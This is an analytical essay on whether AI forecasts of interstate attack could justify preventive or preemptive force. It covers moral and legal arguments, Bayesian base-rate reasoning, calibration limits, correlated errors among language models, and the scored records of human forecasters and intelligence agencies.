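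An AI forecaster may only be extrapolating from past disputes, so it does not detect intentions as an intentionometer would. Intercepted plans would be closer to the evidence McMahan requires, but only against the people who made them. He finds it plausible that volunteers become liable to attack simply by having enlisted, once their government starts to plan an unjust war. He thinks conscripts who know nothing of the plan would have very little liability, if any. He concludes that a state could in principle justify a preventive war but will rarely be able to.

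He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor as an example of legitimate prevention, partly because he believed it caused no casualties. Other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. This shows how easily people can underestimate the harm a strike caused, though it doesn't refute his principle.

Consequentialists answer more directly that the 10,000 people who would die in the attack are innocent too. They say that refusing to strike because of the 2,000 would sacrifice the larger group to spare the government the guilt of killing. McMahan's side has to hold that killing people is much worse than failing to save them. Many people believe this, and a more accurate forecast can't show whether they are right.

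### Evidence about a class and evidence about this rival

A related objection concerns the kind of evidence behind the probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organisers sued a spectator at random for not paying, the probability that he owed them money would be 0.501, enough to meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Almost everyone thinks the spectator should still win, because the organisers have no evidence about him in particular.

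Philosophers disagree about what statistical evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence about an individual must be causally connected to what the person did, as a witness's memory of a man climbing the fence would be. David Enoch and colleagues suggested asking whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation were false. The rodeo's attendance figures fail this test because they would be almost the same whether or not this particular man had paid.

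Under Enoch's test, a forecast of war is evidence about a particular rival if it is based on that rival's own preparations, but not if it is based on general patterns. An agency using a retrieval-augmented forecaster could check this by removing recent reports about the rival and running the forecast again. If the probability hardly changed, the original forecast was based mainly on general patterns.

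The standard reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended at length, is that all evidence depends on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who had a good view are usually right. A class-based forecast might be right 99% of the time and a witness only 80%, and it seems odd to prefer the witness. This reply is convincing about accuracy, but it does less to answer McMahan, whose gene test was more accurate than most witnesses. His *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* criticises Doyle, who would allow some preventive war, for largely overlooking the moral constraint that depends on responsibility.

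The objection to acting on evidence about a class applies mainly to bombing people or locking them up. Nobody has to be guilty before a government checks its radar, calls up its reservists or evacuates a border town, so evidence about a class can be a good reason for these precautions.

### Making states answer for a strike

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane tried to answer the practical objections to preventive force through institutional reform. In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), they argued that such force could be justified to protect basic human rights from very serious harm, but only under rules that held states accountable before and after using it.

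Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a state would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later review before acting. An impartial body would then enter the country where the state had acted and investigate whether its claims had been true. If the claims were unjustified, the state would face penalties, such as paying compensation or more of the cost of rebuilding. If they were justified, governments that had opposed the action might have to share its costs. Buchanan and Keohane also considered letting a state take its case to a coalition of democracies if the Council would not act.

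This addresses the problem of bad faith, because a government that expects inspectors has less reason to exaggerate. A forecast would suit the scheme in some ways, since the state could deposit it in advance, with its date, its definition of an attack and the documents the system had used, and could not revise it later. But inspectors could only look for things that already existed, such as weapons, orders or stockpiles. They might find that a state's evidence of secret preparations was wrong, but they could not check a forecast based on general patterns. The scheme would work best if the Council refused to accept forecasts based on general patterns as a case for force.

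The proposal also requires powerful states to accept penalties. Five of them can veto UN Security Council action, and those five are among the states most able to launch a preventive war. No government has adopted the proposal in the more than twenty years since it was published.

### What legal scholars say about AI

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought governments would inevitably use machine learning to help decide when to fight. They suggest it could estimate how likely an adversary's preparations are to end in an attack. A state could also use it to estimate the damage it would suffer by waiting, the damage it would cause by striking unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy would do in return. Those are most of the terms in the expected-value calculation. Health officials routinely weigh false positives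 against false negatives this way, but the three lawyers doubt that leaders deciding on war are as careful.

The data needed for such forecasts may not exist, because records of past crises are scarce and often not in electronic form. Some systems give no explanation for their results, so a government that relied on one might be unable to give reasons for a strike. A system designed to provide explanations could instead make the decision easier to defend. Officials will probably defer to the system in some cases, which experiments can test.

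Grimal and Pollard go much further, arguing that the law should let an advanced AI system act early if it calculates that doing so would probably do less harm than waiting. The usual objection to striking in 2021 against an attack expected in 2029 is that the state still has eight years to try something else, so force can't be a last resort. They reply that the system could calculate every move between 2021 and 2029 and apply the test of necessity as it will stand in 2029. It would also have to take the aftermath of the war into account. Much of their article is about propaganda and other attempts to influence an adversary's population, but they mean the principle to cover force as well.

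Grimal and Pollard compare the system to a chess engine, but chess has fixed rules, and both players can see every piece. A government does not know all of its rival's options or what the rival's next leader will want. A system that could calculate every move would solve the problem of necessity, but Grimal and Pollard assume this ability without showing that any system has it.

At the other extreme, an international lawyer writing in 2026 argues that AI changes very little. On this view, whether a state may use force depends on whether there was an armed attack, or perhaps an imminent one, and not on how or why its government made the decision. A machine's mistake is therefore treated the same as a general's. If that is right, a forecast can't give a state any legal right that it would otherwise lack. It might still be evidence about whether an attack was imminent, so the dispute would shift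 to how much a forecast is worth as evidence.

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, takes a cautious position on self-defence between the two. If states may act before an attack at all, he would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives. He accepts that AI may help to detect incoming attacks, but he doubts anyone could turn necessity and proportionality into code, because they depend so heavily on context. If somebody did, he expects it would bring as many problems as advantages. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state breaks the ban on force when its AI system attacks something nobody intended it to attack. This would matter if a government connected a forecasting system directly to its weapons.

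Downey (2023), in *Algorithmic predictions and pre-emptive violence*, objects to using algorithmic predictions to justify pre-emptive strikes because, he argues, a prediction is only ever probable while a missile strike is final. Military systems are trained on images that people collected in war zones and labelled with threats in mind, so they tend to find more threats. Their results then look like an objective reason to strike, and officials can pass responsibility to the machine. He begins with the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, which the Trump administration linked at various times to a past attack and to others being planned. The case shows how easily a government can change its account of a threat, but Downey gives no evidence that an algorithm's forecast prompted the strike.

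A forecast is only probable and a strike can't be undone, but that doesn't settle much by itself, because surgeons and judges also make irreversible decisions under uncertainty. The argument about bias is stronger, because a government that strikes after every alarm destroys the evidence that would show whether its forecasts overestimate the threat.

### Three rules a government or developer could adopt

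A developer could train its models to refuse when a user asks for the probability that one state will attack another. This would keep them out of decisions to use force, but it would also deny forecasts to diplomats, aid agencies and people living near the border. A low forecast might restrain an official who was about to strike out of fear. A government that wanted a forecast could build its own system from a model with downloadable weights.

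A second possibility is to allow such forecasts only with stated limits. Each forecast could include its definition of an attack, the system's record on similar questions, the share of the evidence that concerns this rival, and separate probabilities for what would happen if the government negotiated or went on alert. That would give the official most of what the moral arguments call for. But the limits could easily be lost as the number passes through summaries and briefings, and the president may hear only "80%".

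Governments could also forbid officials to use force on the basis of a forecast alone. Officials would need other evidence that the rival had done something, a condition that fits McMahan's account of liability and the legal tests that require commitment to an attack. But some other evidence nearly always exists, and an alarming forecast may lead analysts to read ordinary troop movements as preparations for an attack. The other evidence would also have to be independent of the forecast. If the forecaster raised its probability because of a satellite report, an official who cites both the forecast and the report counts the report twice.

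Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a forecast of war.

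Other official rules do not address such forecasts either. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but that does not settle the disagreement about imminence. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems is about weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. The restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop in 2026 concern fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, neither of which is involved when an official reads a forecast and then orders a pilot to bomb an airfield.

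## Rare events: what a forecast of attack can and cannot tell

A trustworthy probability of attack is hard to get because attacks are rare, yet the legal and moral arguments mostly start from a given probability. A warning system can catch nearly every attack and seldom raise a false alarm in a quiet week, and 99% of its warnings can still be false.

### From a warning to a probability

Suppose a system watches 200 pairs of hostile states. Each week, for each pair, it either warns that one state is about to attack the other or gives no warning. That makes 10,400 pair-weeks a year. Attacks begin in 1 pair-week in 10,000, or about once a year. The system warns before 95% of attacks (its hit rate) and in 1% of the pair-weeks when no attack comes (its false-alarm rate).

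An average year has 1.04 attacks, and the system catches 0.99 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the 10,399 pair-weeks without an attack, or 104 times. So of about 105 warnings a year, only about one is true, a positive predictive value of 0.94%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer and shows what it depends on. Write A for an attack, W for a warning, and P(W | A) for the probability of a warning given that an attack is coming. The probability that an attack and a warning both happen can be written in two ways:

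P(W) × P(A | W) = P(A) × P(W | A)

The same equation holds with "no A" in place of A. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(W):

P(A | W) / P(no A | W) = [P(A) / P(no A)] × [P(W | A) / P(W | no A)]

The left side is the odds of an attack after the warning, or the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The first bracket is the odds before the warning, here 1 to 9,999. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a warning is before an attack as in a quiet week, here 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. The odds after the warning are 95 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 0.94%.

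This probability is a poor basis for a preemptive strike, but it is 94 times the base rate, which may justify calling up radar crews or telephoning the rival's government. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a Bayesian model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and similarly finds that the probability of each possible attack was fairly low, but the consequences were bad enough to make a warning valuable. In the model, the Japanese fleet's radio silence is also strong evidence, which analysts misread at the time.

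Catching every attack would raise the positive predictive value only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. Half the warnings would be true if the system gave about one false alarm a year instead of 104, and nine in ten would be true if it gave one false alarm every nine years.

An official would also have to know these error rates, and the evidence for them may be thin. This is one of the main concerns of *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the sensors that warn American nuclear forces. If a system has caught 19 of the last 20 attacks, its observed hit rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. At one attack a year, even those 20 cases would take about two decades to collect.

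An AI forecaster's probability should already take the base rate into account, so nobody needs to apply the base rate again. But the official with a forecast of 0.8 for the next 30 days can use the same equation to work out how strong the evidence behind it must be. In the example, the base rate over 30 days is about 1 in 2,300. To reach 0.8, the system needs evidence about 9,300 times as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet month. An intercepted order to launch might be that strong, but a rise in hostile newspaper articles could not be.

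### A second warning

Suppose a second system, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, gives a warning about the same pair in the same week. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the official can multiply the odds by 95 again, which makes them 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of 47%. A third independent warning would raise the probability to 99%.

Independence here means that if no attack is coming, a false alarm from one system does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two systems that rely on the same satellite report would not be independent. If the report wrongly indicates an attack, both will probably give a warning, and the second warning adds little or no evidence.

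| How often the second system repeats the first one's false alarms | Likelihood ratio of the second warning | Probability of attack after both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 95 | 47% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.8% |
| Always, because it copies the first | 1 | 0.94% |

Even a modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the gain from adding a second system. If the second system repeats one in ten of the first system's false alarms, the probability of an attack falls from 47% to 8.3%, although neither system's error rates have changed.

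AI forecasters from different companies may share more of their errors than human forecasters do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for people. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two systems that always answered close to 50%, for unrelated reasons, would have almost perfectly correlated errors on this measure. But all three models also gave too much probability to "yes" on average, and comparing their forecasts with each other can't reveal a bias they share.

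Better models may not make a second forecast more independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on standard test questions and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. An agency that wants an independent second opinion would do better to give one system only satellite images and another only intercepted messages than to buy two models that search the same news.

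### How rare are attacks?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 was an assumption, and there is no single number from history to replace it. The political scientist Dan Reiter made the best-known count of wars that began as preemption. In a 1995 article, he examined the interstate wars since 1816 and found three. An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

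Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a much higher figure from databases covering 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. He estimates that 29% were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. Reiter's three would be about 4% of the same list. The counts differ mainly because Lindley includes preventive wars, which he can't separate from preemptive ones because his data do not record how soon the feared attack was expected. He counts a war if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The Carnegie Council article points out that preventive wars look even more common when judged by the attackers' own reasons, because most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively.

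Reiter's count suggests that two states' fear of each other has very rarely driven them into war, which is some comfort to anyone who worries about this. But an official can't use it to work out how often fears of attack are correct (their positive predictive value). Both counts start from wars, so they leave out every crisis in which a government expected an attack, waited, and was not attacked.

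To set the base rate, the official has to choose a reference class, the set of cases to count, and this choice can matter more than the system's output. In *War is on the Rocks*, Mueller (2021) counted only four interstate wars in the previous 30 years, using the usual minimum of 1,000 battle deaths a year. He wrote months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but adding that war would not change the figures below much. The table shows how likely an attack would be after a single warning with a likelihood ratio of 95.

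| Reference class | Weekly base rate | Probability after one warning |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of the world's roughly 190 states, using Mueller's four wars | 1 in 7 million | 0.001% |
| 200 hostile pairs, if all four wars had been among them | 1 in 78,000 | 0.12% |
| The example's assumption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| Pairs with troops massed on the border (an invented figure) | 1 in 100 | 49% |

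The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. One of the databases that Lindley used lists about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used military force, roughly 29 times the number of major wars. A system that counts border shelling as an attack will have a far higher base rate than one that counts only invasions, so its forecasts would be misleading in an argument about the risk of invasion.

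An official who chooses the last row of the table because a rival has, for example, massed troops is probably counting the troops twice, since the system is likely to have used them as evidence too. The official is combining a base rate from the crisis with error rates from ordinary weeks. In weeks when troops are massed on a border, the system's false-alarm rate will be much higher than its usual 1%. If it is 30%, the likelihood ratio in those weeks is only about 3, and a warning raises the probability of attack from 1% to about 3%, not to 49%.

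Training data can cause a similar mistake. *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (King and Zeng, 2001) notes that conflict datasets contain dozens to thousands of times fewer events than non-events. It recommends collecting all the wars and only a small fraction of the peaceful cases, which can cut data collection costs by up to 99%. It also warns that the usual statistical methods can underestimate the probability of rare events, and provides corrections.

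If a training sample leaves out many peaceful cases, the developer has to correct for them. Suppose a developer trains a system on equal numbers of attack weeks and quiet weeks. The odds of attack before any warning would be even, so a warning with a likelihood ratio of 95 would give a 99% probability of attack. At the true base rate, the same warning would give a probability of 0.94%. An official who saw only the 99% figure could not tell that the correction was missing.

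### Why a good record may say little about the highest forecasts

In the 1880s, John Finley, a US Army sergeant, issued twice-daily tornado forecasts for regions east of the Rocky Mountains and reported that 96.6% of them were correct. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) recounts that a critic soon pointed out that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado. Finley did have some skill, but the percentage of correct forecasts did not show it. Tornadoes formed in 1.8% of his 2,803 cases, but in 28 of the 100 cases where he predicted one.

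The Brier score has the same weakness, so a forecaster who always says zero can look excellent. In the example with 200 pairs of states, that forecaster scores 0.0001. If a warning counts as a forecast of 100% and the absence of a warning as 0%, the warning system scores 0.01, a hundred times worse, because of its 104 false alarms. If the system instead gives the correct 0.94% with each warning, it scores 0.000099, only about 1% better than the forecaster who always says zero, even though it catches 95% of attacks.

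This affects how models behave, because developers tune them to improve their scores. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) observes that a general model tuned to reduce its average error is unlikely to predict the onset of a conflict, because the reward for being right is too small to justify the risk of being wrong. The model it presents cannot predict deaths in places that have had none in the past year. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report that 87% of country-months in their data had no deaths from armed conflict. In an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than one that always predicted no change.

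Scoring only the weeks when attacks began would be worse, because a forecaster who always said 100% would get a perfect score. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this in tests described in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026). Working from memory without news reports, it predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage. It caught all 53 escalations, but because it gave the same warning every time, its predictions were right only 25% of the time, which is the base rate, and had a likelihood ratio of 1.

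An official considering a strike cares mostly about calibration at the top of the scale. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecast can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme events. The obvious remedy is to check the highest forecasts separately, but that takes more cases than a government is likely to have. To check a stated 90% to within ten percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, an analyst needs n forecasts such that

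1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.1

which gives n ≈ 35. Checking it to within five points takes about 138. If the stated 90% is right, 35 such forecasts would include 31 or 32 attacks. In a world with one attack a year, that would take about 30 years even if the system gave 90% before every attack. Its developer would have replaced it many times by then, and each new version would need its own record. The 35 cases also have to be separate crises, since four weekly forecasts about the same border dispute are closer to one case than to four.

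Analysts can still learn something from forecasts of very rare events. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on early warning of mass atrocities, quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman on research that found exact probabilities were more accurate than words or coarse scales, especially for very rare events. An agency therefore has good reason to distinguish one forecaster's 1% from another's 4% when deciding which country to watch more closely. To justify force, though, the number has to be right, not just higher than the others.

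Another reason to distrust the highest number on a list is the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. They imagined three options, all worth exactly zero, and an estimate of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats their result that the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but whoever picks the highest tends to pick the one with the largest upward error.

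With 200 pairs of states, the effect is much larger. Suppose every pair has the same true risk of 1 in 10,000, and estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of three. The highest of the 200 estimates will usually be about 20 times too high, or around 1 in 500. That pair will top the official's morning report, although it is no more dangerous than the rest. A system calibrated at the top of the scale would already have moved its extreme estimates towards the base rate, but checking that it is calibrated there takes the same long record of high forecasts.

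### When a strike removes the outcome

When a government strikes first, it can't learn whether the forecast attack would have happened. One missing outcome wouldn't matter much, but governments act on their most alarming forecasts, so the missing outcomes are the ones officials most need. If a government strikes whenever the forecast is above 80%, it will have no usable outcomes for checking forecasts in that range, however long it keeps the system.

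The crises in which a government waits can also give a misleading picture of a system's accuracy. Suppose a calibrated system forecasts an 80% chance of attack in each of 20 crises. In ten of them, the government also has intercepted messages that point to an attack, and the true probability is 95%. In the other ten it has none, and the true probability is 65%. The government strikes in the first ten and waits in the rest. About six or seven attacks follow in the ten crises where it waited, rather than the eight the forecasts implied, so the system looks overconfident even though it was right on average across all 20. If the government instead counts every strike followed by peace as a prevented attack, even a system with no predictive skill will look accurate.

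Doctors have a similar problem. When they treat a patient because of a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the patient never has one, they can't tell whether the treatment prevented it. They can solve much of this problem by comparing large groups of treated and untreated patients. No government would do the same with warnings of attack, because it would have to leave a random half of its most serious warnings unanswered to find out how many were false.

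Some partial substitutes exist. A government could score the system's forecasts for the many pairs of states where it had no intention of acting. That would test the system's general ability, though rivals that hide their preparations from this government may be harder to predict. Before deciding whether to strike, the government could also score shorter-term forecasts, such as whether the rival will move its bombers to forward bases by Thursday. After a war, captured archives may show whether the rival had ordered an attack, although governments also draw up plans that they never carry out. The Forecasting Research Institute lists new methods for resolving unresolvable questions among its main areas of research.

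### With the strike and without it

Even a perfect forecast of attack would not give the official the number needed for the decision. The official has to compare two probabilities: that the rival will attack if there is no strike, and that it will attack if there is one. An ordinary forecast mixes them together, weighted by how likely a strike is:

P(attack) = P(strike) × P(attack | strike) + P(no strike) × P(attack | no strike)

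Suppose a retrieval-augmented forecaster finds news reports that the official's own government is preparing to bomb the rival's airfields, and this evidence implies a 0.5 probability of a strike. The rival will attack with probability 0.95 if the strike happens and 0.65 if it doesn't. The forecast probability of a rival attack is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8. The official may read 0.8 as a reason to strike, even though part of that risk comes from the possible strike itself.

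Even when a forecast of 0.8 is correct, using it as the probability of attack for both waiting and striking can reverse the decision. In the airfield example from the moral argument, the attack would kill 10,000 people. A strike would halve that number but would itself kill 2,000. An official who uses 0.8 for both cases expects 8,000 deaths from waiting and 2,000 + 0.8 × 5,000, or 6,000, from striking. With separate probabilities of 0.65 for waiting and 0.95 for striking, the expected deaths are 6,500 from waiting and 2,000 + 0.95 × 5,000, or 6,750, from striking.

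If the system gave the two conditional forecasts separately, analysts could check that their weighted average equals the overall forecast, as it must. But they could score at most one of the two.

History is a poor guide to how likely a strike is to lead to war. Governments tend to strike in the worst crises, so wars may often follow strikes partly because war was already likely. A system trained on those cases would exaggerate the danger of striking. But there is also some reason not to underestimate that danger. Lindley's 2006 article summarises his earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut, which found that states that started major wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945. They took this as a sign of growing miscalculation, assuming that states start wars expecting to win. Some of those states may have expected to lose but thought waiting would be worse, so the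 figures don't show that every defeated attacker misjudged its chances. They do suggest that a government shouldn't assume its own strike will succeed when it puts a probability on what the rival will do next.

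## How human forecasters and intelligence agencies have scored

The record of human forecasters is the obvious standard for judging an AI system's forecasts of war, but that record is thinner than it should be. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how good they are or which way they tend to err. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, say the same of the American agencies and reject the usual excuse that scoring would be impossible or unwise. Most of the public evidence comes from one psychologist's long study, a few projects run by an American research agency, and one government office in Ottawa.

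### Tetlock's experts and the ACE tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 28,000 predictions by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They easily beat a group of undergraduates. But *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, a Good Authority article by some of Tetlock's later collaborators, recalls that they often struggled to beat simple statistical models, even in their own fields. They were also overconfident. The best were the "foxes", who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, but even their forecasts accounted for only about 20% of the variation in what happened.

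Tetlock found in this study that specialists were no more accurate than "dilettantes", his term for experts forecasting outside their specialities. The finding therefore doesn't show that amateurs match experts, though people often cite the study as proof of that.

In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university and industry teams recruited forecasters and competed to combine their answers into the most accurate probabilities. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from oil prices to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, according to Tetlock and colleagues' *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Each team's score was its average Brier score over all the days the questions were open.

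The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute its success to training people to use base rates and avoid common biases, putting them in teams, and giving more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together. They stayed accurate the following year, so their success was not mainly luck. Researchers now use them as the human baseline in tests of AI forecasters.

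The project also "extremised" its combined forecasts, moving them closer to 0 or 1. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applies a version of the method to 694,442 of the project's forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions. The method first takes a weighted average, p, of recent forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. It then adjusts the average:

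adjusted p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a, which Martin sets at 1.5. An average of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The adjustment turns these into 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89.

The reason for extremising is that each forecaster usually knows something the others don't. If a hundred people each have a different piece of evidence for an attack, the combined evidence is stronger than their average forecast suggests. If they have all read the same article, they have no separate evidence to combine, and extremising makes the group overconfident. An official whose threshold probability was 0.85 would therefore strike or hold back depending on the value of a. Martin takes that value from earlier research on general forecasting questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

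AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project, using these methods, beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%. Teamwork accounted for only a small part of this, since teams of ordinary forecasters did about 10% better than the crowd.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret intelligence by 30%?

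In November 2013, David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts and other secret data. This became the best-known claim about superforecasters. If it were true, a government might reasonably trust a forecast based on public news over the judgement of its own agencies.

The main evidence people cite that the Good Judgment Project outperformed American intelligence analysts is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. The analysts had used a prediction market on their classified network since 2010. They used points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, so a share priced at 60% of its payout implied a probability of about 60%. By the time funding ended in 2020, about 4,300 people had made 190,000 forecasts. Goldstein's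 team compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method had an average daily Brier score, a measure of error, of 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23.

But the winning method combined the forecasts of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, so this was not a comparison of superforecasters with analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have corrected the claim and admitted that its website added to the confusion. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also don't know where Ignatius got his figure, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when he published it.

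Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that part of the project's lead over the analysts came from how the project combined its forecasts. The project's prediction market for volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The project came out ahead only after weighting and extremising its forecasts, which nobody had tried on the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods were almost as good.

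The two markets' similar scores suggest that secret intelligence was not a great advantage on these questions. It may be more useful for forecasting a surprise attack, because a rival tries to keep its preparations secret, whereas public news may be enough to forecast an election or the price of oil. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review also pointed out that analysts could answer questions outside their specialities, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

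A second study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared the same market with the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 highly regarded reports and posted them on the market. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average the market's forecasts were 0.30 away from the outcome and the reports' were 0.42 away.

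Readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. After reading the same report, one official could therefore think an event unlikely and another think it probable.

The study's calibration results are more worrying for anyone who would act on a high number:

| Forecast probability | Happened, of events in the reports | Happened, of events on the market |
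|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Events forecast at around 70% happened only about 30% of the time. All six events that the market put above 80% happened, but a forecaster whose true success rate was only 61% would get six out of six right one time in twenty.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the study did not really test the reports. The five readers gave their own forecasts before estimating what the reports implied, and those who forecast well also produced accurate estimates for the reports. Mandel thinks the readers were partly substituting their own opinions. Their own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188, and improved to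 0.150 after they read the reports. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored 0.252.

None of these scores is impressive. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who said 18% every time would have scored about 0.15 and beaten the market, although nobody knew that rate beforehand. The reasoning in the reports may still have been useful. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the probability the report seemed to imply, and in 32 of those the reader's forecast became more accurate.

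### The Canadian record

The best results from a working intelligence office come from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the prime minister and senior officials. According to an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, its analysts attached numbers to the forecasts in their drafts, but readers of the finished reports saw only words. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts from 2005 to 2011.

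The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes divide this score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every time. The analysts' discrimination removed 0.182 of it, or 76%, compared with 20% for Tetlock's best experts. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Its square root is about 0.127, so the stated probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points.

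Unlike Tetlock's experts, these analysts were underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. The most likely explanation is professional caution, since an analyst who raises a false alarm about something important will be criticized for it.

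These results are good evidence that analysts can forecast well, but the questions were easier than forecasting an attack because the events were much more common. The variance of 0.240 means that they happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, since the variance equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. Attacks are hundreds or thousands of times rarer. The analysts also chose what to predict in their reports, and some of their predictions were fairly safe. For example, they were almost certain that two parties' intense distrust of each other would keep them from forming a stronger alliance.

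Mandel and Barnes left some forecasts out because they were too vague to score. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, and about 16% of all forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Counting the first group as partly right or wrong raises the Brier score to 0.090, and counting the second as 50% forecasts raises it to 0.097, so the omissions don't explain the good result.

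Mandel and Barnes also corrected the underconfidence with the formula that the Good Judgment Project used. The best value of a was 2.2, which reduced the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 4. When they converted the results back to the office's own scale, every 90% became 100% and every 10% became 0%. This made the forecasts more accurate overall, but it would be reckless in a forecast of war. One forecast they quote gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. With the correction, the prime minister would have received a forecast of 0%.

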